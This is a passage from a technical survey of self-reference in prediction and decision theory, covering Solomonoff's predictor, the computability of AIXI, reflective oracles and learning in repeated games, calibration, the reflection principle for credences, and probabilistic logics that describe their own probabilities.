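To learn about programs in general, A needs a much larger set of candidates. It cannot use exactly the programs that halt almost surely, because no program can list them all without including others. Ray Solomonoff's predictor M, published in 1964, also includes programs that may stop producing output. M(x) is the probability that a universal machine, which can run any program, produces output starting with x when its program consists of random coin flips. Equivalently, M is a mixture of all lower semicomputable semimeasures, and it dominates each of them. If someone who knows a computable source makes E errors in predicting its output, M is expected to make at most E plus a term of order √E.

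M(x) is lower semicomputable, but to predict the next bit, A must divide M(x1) by M(x), and estimates of that quotient can rise or fall, as the first section showed. *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that these conditional probabilities are limit-computable but not lower semicomputable.

M is itself one of the semimeasures in its mixture, but an agent that acts on M's predictions need not be. Suppose A and B play matching pennies, where A wins if their bits match and B wins if they differ. A uses M to predict B's next bit, and plays 1 if M gives 1 a probability above 1/2 and 0 otherwise. B makes the same calculation and plays the opposite, so B wins every round. M gives each of B's bits a probability of at most 1/2, and therefore gives the first t bits a probability of at most 2⁻ᵗ. If B had positive weight w in the mixture,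 this probability could never fall below w, so B's weight must be 0.

It also follows that M isn't computable. If it were, B would be an ordinary program and would have positive weight. The same argument rules out any computable predictor that dominates all computable sources.

### How computable AIXI is

AIXI, introduced in the previous section, uses a mixture built like M, so it has the same problem. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, worked out how hard AIXI's actions are to compute when it plans without a time limit. The table gives the levels they prove sufficient.

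| Agent | Choosing within ε of the best value | Choosing an exactly optimal action |
|---|---|---|
| Knows its environment, which is computable | Computable | Limit-computable |
| AIXI, counting all rewards | Limit-computable | Limit-computable with a halting oracle |
| AIXI, original formula | Limit-computable with a halting oracle | Limit-computable with an oracle that also decides halting for programs that use a halting oracle |

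Choosing an exactly optimal action is harder because of ties, as in the previous section. The original formula adds another difficulty. AIXI's hypotheses are semimeasures, so an environment may end, but the formula counts only rewards in histories that go on forever. Suppose one action gives a reward of 1 and then the environment ends, while the other gives 0.01 and the environment continues with no further rewards. Under the original formula, the first action has value 0, so AIXI chooses the second. Leike and Hutter's alternative formula is easier to compute and counts every reward, so AIXI chooses the first.

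Those are upper limits on the difficulty. Leike and Hutter also prove lower limits. They show that no version of AIXI is computable and that, for some universal machines, AIXI with the original formula isn't limit-computable even if it only has to come within a certain ε of the best value.

The proof that AIXI is not computable resembles the argument about B. If AIXI's strategy were computable, there would be a computable environment that runs it, gives a reward of 0 as long as the agent's actions match it, and gives a reward of 1 forever after the first deviation. This environment has some positive weight w in AIXI's mixture. When AIXI interacts with this environment, it learns to predict rewards of 0, so its estimate of its own future reward eventually falls below w. But AIXI must value a deviation at w or more, because this environment has kept at least its original weight. AIXI would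 therefore deviate from its own strategy, which is a contradiction.

Any deterministic strategy that is lower semicomputable is also computable. AIXI's strategy is deterministic and not computable, so it is not lower semicomputable either. The hypotheses of one AIXI therefore don't include an environment that outputs the actions of a second AIXI. As in the earlier cases of mutual prediction, a halting oracle doesn't help.

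### A dominant predictor that queries itself

Reflective oracles close this gap. Completion makes every program's output probabilities add up to 1, so we can list all programs that use the oracle without finding out which of them halt. Binary search gives these probabilities to any accuracy. If A's prior weights are computable and add up to 1, A can use the oracle to compute the mixture and its conditional probabilities, so the mixture is also in the set.

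Priors like Solomonoff's need more care because their weights are only lower semicomputable, and A can't compute how far their sum falls below 1. With such weights, the denominator P(x) is also only lower semicomputable, which is what makes M's predictions hard to compute.

Wyeth and colleagues solve this with a program Q that has its own source code. Let Q*(x) be the completed probability that Q prints x, one bit at a time. After the history x, Q finds Q*(x) by querying the oracle about itself, and then prints the bit b with probability

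(w₁B₁(xb) + w₂B₂(xb) + …) / Q*(x).

Q can compute the denominator with the oracle and produce rising lower bounds on the numerator. These give rising lower bounds on the quotient, which is enough to sample from it. Q never runs itself, and it queries the oracle only about its own behaviour after shorter histories.

If the two quotients add up to less than 1, Q fails to halt with the remaining probability, and the oracle completes it. The completed probability of b after x is therefore at least the quotient above. Multiplying by Q*(x) gives

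Q*(xb) ≥ w₁B₁(xb) + w₂B₂(xb) + …,

so Q* dominates every program in the set.

For example, suppose there are only two candidates. B₁ has weight 1/2 and prints 1 with probability 0.8 each time. B₂ has weight 1/4 and prints 1 with probability 0.4 each time. Q first prints 1 with probability 0.5 and 0 with probability 0.25. The oracle splits the missing 0.25 between them, which could make the completed probabilities 0.6 and 0.4. The weighted probability of 11 is 0.32 + 0.04 = 0.36, so after a first 1, Q divides 0.36 by 0.6 and prints a second 1 with probability 0.6. The completed probability of 11 is then at least 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36, as dominance requires. Here Q could have divided the weights by their total, 3/4, but Solomonoff's weights have no computable total.

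### Convergence in known games

The same construction works for strategies. A player who expects each opponent to play according to such a mixture can use the oracle to compute a best response, as in the previous section. Because this best response is a program that uses the oracle, it has positive weight in every player's mixture, so the players' beliefs contain a grain of truth.

Wyeth and colleagues can therefore apply Kalai and Lehrer's theorem. In any computable, infinitely repeated game with known payoffs and visible moves, Bayesian players who share a reflective oracle will, with probability 1, eventually play almost as in an ε-Nash equilibrium, where no player could gain more than ε by changing strategy. This holds for any ε above 0. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* stated that every player must also know that the others are Bayesian. Wyeth and colleagues correct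 that statement.

In matching pennies, players who care almost entirely about the current round end up choosing each side about half the time. Their programs query the oracle to choose between equally good actions, and its answers may be random. A Bayesian player always has some deterministic best response, but such responses may not be computable with the oracle.

### Convergence in unknown games

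If the players must also learn the rules, Bayesian best responses may never approach an equilibrium. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* gives an example in matching pennies where neither player knows the game or that there is an opponent. Player 1 repeats heads, heads, tails forever, and player 2 always shows heads. Player 1 wins two thirds of the rounds, and player 2 could win every round by showing the opposite of player 1's pattern. Each player's prior gives positive weight to the truth, but it gives a very high probability to environments in which any departure from the current routine leads to a reward of 0 forever. Since the routine yields some reward, neither player ever tests this belief.

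Thompson sampling avoids this by adding exploration. The player draws one environment at random according to the current weights, follows the best strategy for that environment for a period, and then draws again. Each period must be long enough that the rewards after it carry at most a fraction εₜ of the total weight on rewards from the start of the period onward, where εₜ shrinks to 0. If each reward counts 0.95 times as much as the one before, a period lasts 14 steps when εₜ is 1/2 and 90 steps when it is 1/100.

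Wyeth and colleagues prove that if all players use Thompson sampling over the environments computable with the reflective oracle, then for every ε above 0, the probability that a player's strategy is within ε of a best response approaches 1. This holds for any computable game with any number of players, even if the game doesn't consist of repeated rounds. If the oracle is limit-computable, so are the strategies. The prior weights must be computable and add up to 1, because otherwise drawing an environment might fail.

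The players may still respond badly after histories that never occur, since they can't learn about those. The result also compares a player only with the best that is still possible, so a player whose experiment has led to a permanent loss counts as playing optimally if it can no longer do better.

### Nachbar's conditions

Before reflective oracles, several proofs suggested that no interesting set of strategies could have this property. John Nachbar (1997 and 2005) studied repeated games like matching pennies, in which no action is always at least as good as the others. In these games, the payoff a player can guarantee by committing to a fixed action is also less than the lowest payoff the opponent could limit them to. Nachbar proved that no set of strategies for such a game meets all four conditions in the table. The table follows Wyeth and colleagues' account.

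| Condition | What it requires | Programs with a reflective oracle |
|---|---|---|
| Learnability | Each player learns to predict the other's actions | Met, because the prior is dominant |
| Caution and symmetry | Simple changes to a strategy in the set, such as renaming its actions, give another strategy in the set | Met, because programs can make any computable change |
| Purity | For some fixed ε > 0, every random strategy has a deterministic counterpart in the set that takes only actions to which the random strategy gives a probability above ε | Not met |
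| Consistency | Each player always has an ε-best response in the set | Met, because best responses are computable with the oracle |

In matching pennies, let S be player 1's ε-best response and S′ its deterministic counterpart. By symmetry, player 2 can use a strategy that computes the move of S′ and plays the opposite. S makes the same move as S′ with probability above ε, so S loses more than an ε share of the rounds on average. But if player 1 has learned to predict player 2, player 1 could win every round, which contradicts the assumption that S is an ε-best response.

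With a reflective oracle, some random strategies have no such counterpart. Let T₁, T₂, T₃ and so on be all the programs that use the oracle. In round t, the strategy R queries the oracle about whether Tₜ would show heads with probability above 1/2, then shows tails if the answer is yes and heads if it is no. If Tₜ is deterministic, R gives probability 0 to the move Tₜ makes in round t, so no deterministic program on the list can be R's counterpart. R is also on the list, as Tₖ for some k. In round k it queries the oracle about itself, like Reverser, and shows each side with probability 1/2.

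### Foster and Young's random payoffs

Dean Foster and Peyton Young (2001) showed that learning can also fail when each payoff changes before the game starts by a small amount drawn from a continuous distribution. In matching pennies, a rational player randomizes only if both actions have exactly the same expected value. With these payoffs, such a tie has probability 0, so both players act deterministically. If they learned to predict each other, the losing player would exploit the other's predictable moves. So with probability 1 they neither learn to predict each other nor reach an equilibrium.

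The construction with a reflective oracle violates the assumption about payoffs. There are only countably many programs, so almost every number drawn from a continuous distribution is uncomputable even with the oracle, and a game with such payoffs is outside the set. Wyeth and colleagues add that the argument about ties also fails in their setting. The players' mixtures include programs that sometimes don't halt, and the way the oracle completes them can shift the expected values enough to make those of the two actions exactly equal.

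The reply about payoffs defends the convergence theorem but also limits its scope. If players' payoffs contain continuous random noise, Foster and Young's result applies instead of the theorem.

### The shared oracle

The most serious objection to the construction is that all players must use the same reflective oracle. There are many reflective oracles, and each probability measure on sequences is computable with at least one of them. If B uses a different oracle from A, B may follow a strategy that no program can compute with A's oracle. A's mixture then gives that strategy weight 0, and the convergence theorem no longer applies.

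Wyeth and colleagues call the assumption of a shared oracle critical but hard to justify for separate players. They argue that people have roughly comparable computing power and must stop reasoning about each other at some point, and they offer a reflective oracle as one possible model of where people stop. A shared oracle is easier to defend for a single agent that predicts both itself and its environment. In that case, the environment doesn't need to use the oracle, as long as some program with the oracle can reproduce the environment. More speculatively, they suggest that members of a common culture, or parts of one mind, might share something like an oracle.

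Limit-computability suggests a more concrete way to share an oracle. Players who list the queries in the same order and follow the same search rule approximate the same oracle. But they must agree on these conventions before they play, and neither player can tell at any stage whether the current answers are final. The "reflective universal inductor" of *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* also relies on sharing, because the agents must all query the same inductor.

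### Learning a rule that covers only some bits

The results so far assume that a single program generates everything A sees, but sometimes only part of the data follows a computable rule. For example, every even-numbered bit might repeat the bit before it, while the odd-numbered bits form an arbitrary sequence, possibly an uncomputable one. A good predictor should still learn the rule for the even-numbered bits.

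Solomonoff's M can fail to do so, as in the previous section's example of percepts that copy the agent's actions. Tor Lattimore, Marcus Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane built such a sequence in 2011 by using M's predictions to choose the odd bits. They also proved that the normalized version of M, whose probabilities for the next bit add up to 1, learns deterministic rules of this kind.

Kusum proves that the dominant predictor with a reflective oracle learns the rule whatever the odd bits are. Call the predictor Q*, as before, and consider a hypothesis H that uses Q*'s own probabilities for the odd bits and predicts with certainty that each even bit repeats the one before. A program can compute H from Q*'s forecasts, so H is in the set of hypotheses, and Q* dominates it. On a sequence that obeys the rule, H and Q* give the same probabilities to the odd bits, and H gives every even bit probability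 1. If p₂, p₄ and so on are the probabilities that Q* gives to the correct even bits, dominance therefore implies that

p₂ × p₄ × p₆ × … ≥ 2⁻⁽ᴷ⁺ᶜ⁾.

K is the length in bits of the shortest description of the rule. C is a constant that depends on the predictor and the programming language, but not on the rule.

The product can stay above a positive number only if the probabilities approach 1. If K + C is 100, Q* gives the correct even bit a probability of 1/2 or less at most 100 times, and a probability of 0.9 or less at most 657 times. These maximum counts are smaller for a rule with a shorter description.

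The argument doesn't work for M because M's conditional probabilities are not lower semicomputable, so the corresponding H need not be among M's hypotheses. Leike and Hutter use the same reasoning to show that these probabilities are not lower semicomputable. If they were, M would dominate H and learn the rule on every sequence, which contradicts the example of Lattimore and colleagues.

Kusum also covers rules that only restrict a probability. A rule might state that after two 1s in a row, the next bit is 1 with probability between 0.6 and 0.8, and leave everything else open. Here H moves Q*'s forecast to the nearest permitted value, for example from 0.5 to 0.6. Let dₜ be the distance of Q*'s forecast for bit t from the permitted range. For every source that obeys the rule, computable or not, Kusum proves that

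2 E[d₁² + d₂² + d₃² + …] ≤ (K + C) ln 2.

With K + C = 100, the expected number of forecasts that miss the range by more than 0.1 is at most 3,466. If the permitted range is a single number, the forecasts approach that number whenever the rule applies. It is an open question whether this also holds for the normalized version of M.

### Calibration on every sequence

A forecaster is calibrated if events to which it gives probability 70% happen about 70% of the time. A Bayesian forecaster should be calibrated if its prior describes the data. Kusum proves a form of calibration for Q* that holds on every data sequence.

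The proof compares Q* with a hypothesis H that corrects a supposed bias in Q*. Suppose Q* often forecasts a 1 with probability 0.7, but a 1 follows 80% of the time. At those times, H multiplies the probability of a 1 by 1.15, giving 0.805, and the probability of a 0 by 0.65, giving 0.195. The ratio of H's probability for the data to Q*'s then grows by about 2.6% per such forecast, on average. Dominance limits that ratio, and if the limit is 2¹⁰⁰, such a bias can last for only about 2,700 forecasts.

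In Kusum's theorem, each forecast has a weight that depends computably on its value. For example, the weight could rise from 0 for a forecast of 0.65 to 1 for a forecast of 0.7, then fall back to 0 at 0.75. If the total weight grows without limit, the weighted average difference between outcomes and forecasts approaches 0. The weight can't jump from 0 to 1 at a cutoff, because a program would then have to decide which side of the cutoff the forecast is on.

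The restriction to smooth weights matters for a sequence in which each bit is 1 if Q* gave it a probability below 1/2 of being 1, and 0 otherwise. Every forecast below 1/2 is followed by a 1, so a test with a sharp cutoff at 1/2 could find a large error. But Q* can make forecasts below 0.49 or above 0.51 only finitely often, because a smooth weight on either group would otherwise reveal a bias. The same is true for any narrower band around 1/2, so the forecasts converge to 1/2.

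### Reading every hypothesis from one predictor's forecasts

Any hypothesis that a program can compute from Q*'s forecasts is in the set that Q* dominates. Kusum asks whether the converse can also hold, so that a program can compute every hypothesis in the set from those forecasts.

Even when one predictor dominates another, its forecasts may not be enough to compute the other's. For any predictor that gives every finite string positive probability, Kusum constructs a second one whose probability for every string is between half and twice the first one's. The two predictors' forecasts differ only after the histories 0, 10, 110, 1110 and so on. These differences are small, and they encode a sequence that no program can compute, even given the first predictor's forecasts.

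The same histories can store useful information instead. Kusum assigns each of them to one pair, made up of a hypothesis and a history. If the hypothesis gives probability p to a 1 after the history in its pair, the new predictor gives probability f = (1 + p)/3 to a 1 after the history assigned to that pair. Anyone who knows the assignment can then calculate p as 3f − 1. For instance, if f is 0.6, p is 0.8.

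A sequence has at most one first 0, so the change affects at most one forecast along it. The new predictor gives every string at least a third of the probability that Q* gives it, so its total log loss is at most log₂ 3 (about 1.6) bits higher. It is therefore still dominant. Kusum leaves open whether Q* already had this property.

A program that can look up the new predictor's forecasts can compute every hypothesis in the set without querying the reflective oracle directly. But it must be able to look up forecasts even for histories that may never occur.

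## Conditions that refer to an agent's own probabilities

If a forecaster is calibrated, other agents have a reason to adopt its forecasts. Someone who knows nothing about tomorrow's weather except that a calibrated forecaster gives rain a probability of 70% should give it 70% too. The reflection principle turns this into a rule for conditional probabilities. A treats B as an expert about an event R if

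P(R | B's credence in R is p) = p

for every value p that B's credence may have, where P stands for A's probabilities. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, credits the term "expert" to Haim Gaifman, whose expert can be anyone whose probabilities A trusts. In the version that Bas van Fraassen proposed in 1984, B is A's own later self. A's credence today must then equal the average of the credences A may have later, weighted by how likely each one is.

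### When the principle holds

In the partition model, an agent that has only the shared prior obeys the principle. Suppose someone rolls a fair die, and Bob learns only whether the result is in {1, 2}, {3, 4} or {5, 6}. Let R be the event that the result is 2, 4, 5 or 6. Bob's credence in R is 1/2 if the result is at most 4, and 1 otherwise. The condition "Bob's credence in R is 1/2" is therefore true for the results 1, 2, 3 and 4. R includes two of these four, so its conditional probability is also 1/2.

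The general proof is just as short. The worlds in which Bob's credence is p make up a union of his cells, and in each of these cells b, P(R ∩ b) = p × P(b). Adding these equations over the cells gives

P(R and Bob's credence is p) = p × P(Bob's credence is p),

and dividing by the last factor gives the principle. The proof still works if A has some information, as long as Bob knows everything A knows. An agent that never forgets stands in this relation to its later self, which gives van Fraassen's version.

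In *Superconditioning*, Huttegger (2024) proves that if a prior and a set of possible later credences satisfy a general form of the reflection principle, then there is a model in which the later credences result from conditioning the prior.

The die example shows why the proof needs its assumptions. If A's prior makes even results twice as likely as odd ones, A assigns R probability 2/3 given that Bob's credence is 1/2. If A has the same prior as Bob but has seen that the result is even, this conditional probability is 1, because only 2 and 4 remain. If Bob misread the die or miscalculated, his credence may be unrelated to R.

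### Trusting one's later self

Van Fraassen defended his version with a betting argument. Suppose Ann gives a probability of 1/2 to her credence in rain being 0.8 tomorrow. Today, her probability for rain, conditional on having that credence tomorrow, is only 0.6. A bookmaker buys a ticket from her for $0.60 that pays $1 if it rains, and the sale counts only if her credence tomorrow is 0.8. If it is, the bookmaker sells the ticket back to her for $0.80, gaining $0.20 whether or not it rains. The bookmaker also makes an even bet with her, losing $0.10 if her credence tomorrow is 0.8 and winning $0.10 if it isn't. Ann considers each bet fair when she makes it, but she loses $0.10 in every case.

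Many philosophers nevertheless reject the principle because of counterexamples, which Briggs sorts into six types. David Christensen imagined a drug, LSQ, that makes people 99% certain that they can fly by flapping their arms. Someone who knows they will take LSQ shouldn't be 99% certain of this now, because their later credence won't come from conditioning. In William Talbott's example, a person eating spaghetti expects to forget this dinner and to remember only that they have spaghetti 10% of the time. Their credence that they are having spaghetti at this dinner should not fall to 10% now, because they have information that their later self will lack. *Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* shows that a general form of the principle holds for agents who always know the time and never forget, but fails for agents who forget.

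Briggs therefore restricts the principle to agents who are certain that they will condition correctly on true evidence. For everyone else, Briggs proves the formula

P(R | my later credence in R is r) = r − D,

where D is the average amount by which r exceeds the credence that the agent's later evidence would justify. In an example from Patrick Maher, a magician named Persi will report how a fair coin landed and convince you completely. You are now 90% certain that he will know, and if he doesn't, he will guess. Given that you will later be certain of heads, your probability for heads should now be 0.9 + 0.1 × 1/2 = 0.95, so D is 0.05.

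Briggs agrees with van Fraassen about one of the six cases. A scientist in a small town believes a bold hypothesis but knows that most such scientists come to doubt their hypotheses for good reasons within three months. Briggs argues that if the scientist expects to respond correctly to true evidence, the expected doubts should already lower the scientist's credence in the hypothesis.

The betting argument still needs to be explained in light of the counterexamples. Christensen answers that credences held at different times don't have to cohere. Briggs objects that this would also undermine the betting argument for conditioning, and proposes that Ann's guaranteed loss reveals self-doubt instead of incoherence. Ann loses because she suspects that her later credence will be wrong, and this suspicion may be reasonable.

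### When the event depends on the expert's credence

The proof also assumes that R is a fixed set of worlds. In the partition model, no set of worlds S can be the event "Bob's credence in S is below 1/2". Bob's credence is constant on each of his cells, so S would have to contain each cell completely or not at all. If S contained a cell, Bob's credence in S there would be 1, so the cell could not belong to S. If S left a cell out, his credence in S there would be 0, so the cell would have to belong to S.

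Such events can still occur if an agent's credence arises in some other way. *Self-Referential Probability* (Campbell-Moore 2016) adapts an example from Hilary Greaves in which Alice's boss will promote her if and only if her credence that she will be promoted is below 1/2. Suppose A learns that Alice's credence is p. A's probability for the promotion is then 1 if p is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. This probability never equals p, because p cannot be 1 if it is below 1/2, and cannot be 0 if it is at least 1/2. So A cannot treat Alice as an expert on her own promotion.

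This causes no trouble for A. If A thinks that Alice's credence is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.7, A's probability for the promotion is 1/2. A can also compute the conditional probability from approximations to p, unless p is exactly 1/2, because the conditional probability jumps from 1 to 0 there.

Noise removes the jump, as it did for other conditions on a credence. Suppose A considers all values of Alice's credence equally likely and reads her credence with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.01. A's probability for the promotion is 84% after a reading of 0.49, 50% after a reading of 0.5 and 16% after a reading of 0.51. A's probability now equals the reading only when the reading is 0.5.

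Alice has a harder problem, because she may know her own credence. Michael Caie proposed that agents like her should adopt the credences that would be most accurate if they adopted them. Suppose we measure inaccuracy by adding the squared errors of Alice's credences in getting the promotion and in not getting it. If both credences are 1/2, she doesn't get it, and the total is 1/4 + 1/4 = 1/2. If she instead has a credence of 1/2 in getting it and 1 in not getting it, the total falls to 1/4, the lowest possible. So Caie's proposal recommends these credences, even though they add up to 1.5. Campbell-Moore shows that the proposal can even require negative credences, rejects it, and suggests that Alice should judge the accuracy of new credences by her current ones. Bowen (2021), in *Self-Referential Probability and Rationality*, argues that agents should suspend judgment about claims that depend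 on their own credences.

### Knowing the code, the credence and what the other knows

If A knows B's source code and B's calculation doesn't depend on A's, A can find B's credence by running B. This isn't circular, even if B's credence is about A. Two programs can each contain the other's code without circularity, as long as one of them can finish without the other's result.

Knowing B's credence is different, because A may learn the number without knowing how B arrived at it. This is not circular either, because B's credence is already settled when A learns it, so A only has to condition on it.

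Conditions on credences can become circular when Ann and Bob each know the other's credence and each know that the other knows. For an event R that does not depend on their credences, the circular conditions have a solution. Robert Aumann proved in 1976 that if two agents share a prior and their credences in an event are common knowledge, the credences are equal. The set M of worlds in which it is common knowledge that Ann's credence in R is a and Bob's is b is a union of cells of Ann's information partition and also a union of cells of Bob's. Ann's credence in R is a in each of her cells in M, so adding over those cells gives P(R | M) = a. Adding over Bob's cells in the same way gives P(R | M) = b, so a = b.

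If B treats A as an expert, the two agents cannot have consistent credences in the event "B's credence in this event is below 1/2". A knows B's credence, so A's credence is 1 if B's is below 1/2, and 0 otherwise. B knows A's credence and adopts it. B's credence would then have to be 1 if it is below 1/2 and 0 if it is not, which is impossible. The programs that copied and reversed each other had the same problem, but they could avoid it by printing at random. The agents cannot, because each must have a definite credence that the other knows.

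A machine's exact knowledge of its own code can also conflict with its trust in itself. An idealized truthful machine that can do arithmetic and reason about itself cannot know both its own code and its own truthfulness. Timothy Carlson proved that such a machine can know that it is truthful and that it has some code, without knowing which code. Alexander (2013), in *A machine that knows its own code*, constructed a truthful machine that knows exactly which code it has but does not know that it is truthful. *Self-referential theories* (2020) studies families of such machines that refer to one another. These results concern knowledge rather than credences, but the reflection principle also expresses trust, and it leads to a similar conflict when an agent applies it to its own current credences.

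### One assignment that describes itself

Logicians study this conflict using a formal language with a symbol for the agent's own probabilities. A sentence in this language can refer to its own probability through the same quotation trick that lets a program contain its own source code.

Let P assign a probability to every sentence of such a language. P is coherent over a theory T, a list of axioms such as those of arithmetic, if we can spread probability over the possible worlds in which the axioms hold so that P gives each sentence the total probability of the worlds in which it is true. Gaifman proved in 1964 that three conditions are enough for coherence, as *Logical Induction* (2016) explains. Sentences that T proves get probability 1, sentences that T refutes get probability 0, and if T proves that two sentences can't both be true, the probability of "one or the other" is the sum of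 their probabilities.

Let G be the sentence "P(G) is below 1/2", and suppose that P has exact self-knowledge, so that it assigns probability 1 to the true statement of what P(G) is. If P(G) is below 1/2, that statement implies G, so P(G) must be 1. If P(G) is at least 1/2, the statement implies that G is false, so P(G) must be 0. Both cases are contradictory, so a coherent P can't have exact self-knowledge.

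The reflection principle fails for a related reason if an agent applies it to its current credences. *Axioms for Typefree Subjective Probability* (Cieśliński, Horsten and Leitgeb, 2022) shows that this version, which van Fraassen called uncontroversial, is inconsistent with basic axioms of probability. Let L be the sentence "P(L) is below 1". Given that P(L) = 1, L is false, so its conditional probability is 0, but the principle requires it to be 1. To avoid this, the condition "P(L) = 1" must have probability 0. But this condition is the negation of L, so P(L) is 1.

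An agent could be in this state without contradicting itself, since it would only be wrong about its own probability for L. The contradiction appears if the agent accepts the principle as an axiom, because it can then follow the proof itself and become certain that P(L) is 1, and therefore that L is false. Cieśliński and colleagues point out that van Fraassen's version for later selves has the same problem whenever an agent expects its credences to stay the same.

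### Knowing every open interval

Paul Christiano, Eliezer Yudkowsky, Marcello Herreshoff and Mihály Bárász found a weaker kind of self-knowledge that is consistent. They worked on Christiano's idea together at a week-long workshop of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and described the result in a 2013 draft, *Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic*. Alfred Tarski had proved that a sufficiently expressive language cannot define truth for its own sentences, and MIRI's *Early draft of naturalistic reflection paper* (2013) calls the result a "loophole" in that theorem.

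Their rule, which applies to all sentences φ and all fractions a and b, is

if a < P(φ) < b, then P("a < P(φ) < b") = 1.

P is therefore certain that each of its values lies in every open interval that contains it, but P need not be certain of the exact value. If the rule used closed intervals, which include their endpoints, a and b could be equal, and P would again have exact self-knowledge.

This rule forces the probability of G, the sentence "P(G) is below 1/2", to be exactly 1/2. If P(G) were 0.4, P would assign probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.3 and 0.5, and therefore probability 1 to G. If P(G) were 0.6, P would assign probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.5 and 0.7, and therefore probability 0 to G. If P(G) is 1/2, P assigns probability 1 to P(G) being between 0.49 and 0.51, between 0.499 and 0.501, and so on. But each of these intervals contains numbers on both sides of 1/2,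 so P can still assign probability 1/2 to G. Yudkowsky's *Reflection in Probabilistic Logic* (2013) describes a similar case with a threshold of 30%, in which P assigns about 30% probability to the sentence's own probability being slightly below 0.3 and 70% to its being slightly above.

For each interval around 1/2, P can be certain that P(G) lies inside it without being certain that P(G) equals 1/2. This is possible because the axioms do not rule out infinitesimals, which are positive numbers smaller than 1/n for every ordinary n. P gives half its weight to worlds in which P(G) is below 1/2 by an infinitesimal amount.

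As a result, P violates a limit rule that many people expect probabilities to satisfy. For each n, P assigns probability 1 to the sentence "P(G) is within 1/n of 1/2". Under the limit rule, P would also assign probability 1 to the single sentence "for every n, P(G) is within 1/n of 1/2". But that sentence implies that G is false, so its probability is at most 1/2. Cieśliński and colleagues find a related conflict. Adding the limit rule to their own axioms gives a theory that is consistent but can't be true of the ordinary numbers.

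The interval rule also limits how much conditioning on statements about P can change its probabilities. If P(φ) lies strictly inside an interval, the condition "P(φ) is in this interval" has probability 1, so conditioning on it changes nothing. If P(φ) lies strictly outside the interval, the condition has probability 0. The condition can have an intermediate probability only if P(φ) is exactly at an endpoint. One example is the condition "P(G) is below 1/2". Given this condition, the probability of G is 1, so the reflection principle still fails at the threshold.

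### The fixed-point proof

Christiano and colleagues prove that for every consistent theory T whose axioms do not mention P, some coherent P gives probability 1 to all the axioms and obeys the interval rule. *Walkthrough of “Definability of Truth in Probabilistic Logic”* sketches the proof, which, like the proof for reflective oracles, uses Kakutani's theorem.

Start with any coherent assignment F as a candidate. Let f(F) be the set of coherent assignments that are certain that the symbol P behaves like F, in the sense that they give probability 1 to "a < P(φ) < b" whenever F(φ) lies between a and b. An assignment that belongs to its own set, f(P), obeys the interval rule. Kakutani's theorem says that one exists if three conditions hold:

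- f(F) is never empty. Take any world in which the axioms hold and let the symbol P stand for F there. The assignment that gives 1 to every sentence true in this world and 0 to the rest belongs to f(F).
- f(F) contains all mixtures of its members, because mixing two assignments that are certain of a sentence gives a third that is also certain of it.
- Limits cause no trouble. If candidates F₁, F₂, F₃ and so on converge to F, and F(φ) lies strictly between a and b, then from some point on the candidates' values do too. Assignments chosen from their sets are then certain of "a < P(φ) < b", and so is any limit of these assignments.

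The proof needs open intervals for the last condition. A sequence of values can converge to 1/2 without reaching it, so certainty about exact values could be lost in the limit.

For the sentence G, the sets look like the graph for Reverser, and every fixed point again gives the value 1/2. Fallenstein got the idea for the predecessor of reflective oracles partly from this principle. That predecessor also applies only to conditions that remain true under every sufficiently small change in the assignment.

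### What the assignment cannot believe about itself

P obeys the interval rule for every sentence, but it cannot assign probability 1 to the claim that it does. The rule implies that P(G) is exactly 1/2, which makes G false, so if P assigned that claim probability 1, it would have to assign G probability 0.

Let K be the statement that P is coherent and obeys the interval rule for all sentences. *Reflective probabilistic logic cannot assign positive probability to its own coherence and an inner reflection principle* proves that no coherent P that obeys the rule can give K positive probability. A short proof uses the sentence L, "P(L) is below 1". K implies that P(L) is 1, because if P(L) were lower, the interval rule would give probability 1 to "P(L) is below 1", which is L itself. So K implies that L is false. If K has positive probability, say 0.01, then P(L) is at most 0.99. The interval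 rule then gives L probability 1, a contradiction.

An agent that wants to trust itself more therefore can't start with a small credence in its own reliability and raise it by conditioning on evidence. Its credence is 0, and conditioning can't raise a credence of 0.

### Why the assignment is not computable

No program can compute a coherent assignment P over arithmetic, whether or not P obeys the interval rule. *Inductive Coherence* (2016) traces this to the requirement that every theorem have probability 1. If a deterministic program halts, arithmetic can prove what it printed. P must therefore give the sentence "this program prints 1" probability 1 if the program prints 1, and probability 0 if it prints 0.

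A program that computed P would thus be a predictor that always halts, is accurate about all such programs, and can be run by them. The program D already rules out such a predictor, because D does the opposite of what the predictor outputs about it.

Limit-computable assignments exist if we require only coherence. *At the Edge of Putnam's Program* (2026) builds them with a standard construction that needs only a halting oracle. The construction goes through all sentences in order and accepts each one that is consistent with the axioms and the sentences accepted so far. The oracle can check consistency because a sentence is inconsistent with the others exactly when a search for a contradiction halts. Accepted sentences get probability 1 and the rest get 0. Mixing several such assignments gives probabilities in between.

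### A self-reflective distribution with a halting oracle

In the theorem of Christiano and colleagues, P is a new symbol, and the axioms do not provide a way to calculate its values. *A limit-computable, self-reflective distribution*, which presents joint work with Sam Eisenstat, replaces the symbol with a formula of arithmetic. The formula defines a particular coherent distribution that obeys the interval rule for its own defining formula. A program with a halting oracle can compute this distribution, so its values are limit-computable.

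When a formula rather than a new symbol represents the distribution, the axioms may prove that the distribution doesn't have certain values. If a candidate has those values, no coherent assignment can be certain that the distribution behaves like the candidate, so the candidate's set is empty and Kakutani's theorem does not apply.

The construction prevents this by searching for a proof from the axioms that the distribution does not behave in some particular way on finitely many sentences. If it finds one, it makes the distribution behave in the way the proof ruled out. The axioms could then also prove that the distribution does behave that way, so they would be inconsistent. As long as the axioms are consistent, the search finds no such proof, and they rule out no pattern of behaviour on finitely many sentences. Ackerman and colleagues' program for defeating general methods of conditioning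 used a similar strategy.

If the search finds nothing, the program uses the oracle to complete a theory which states that a coherent assignment obeying the interval rule exists. Kakutani's theorem ensures that this theory is consistent. The program then reads each probability from the completed theory as a sequence of shrinking intervals.

This distribution is not computable, but neither is any other coherent distribution. It assigns probability 1 to every true statement that one of its own values lies in a given open interval, but someone who reasons only from the axioms can learn almost nothing about those values. The post describes this as a weakness for agents that need to reason about themselves. A commenter thought it was less of a problem, because an agent could condition on observations of its own probabilities as long as it had no fixed false beliefs about them.

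### Reflecting only averages

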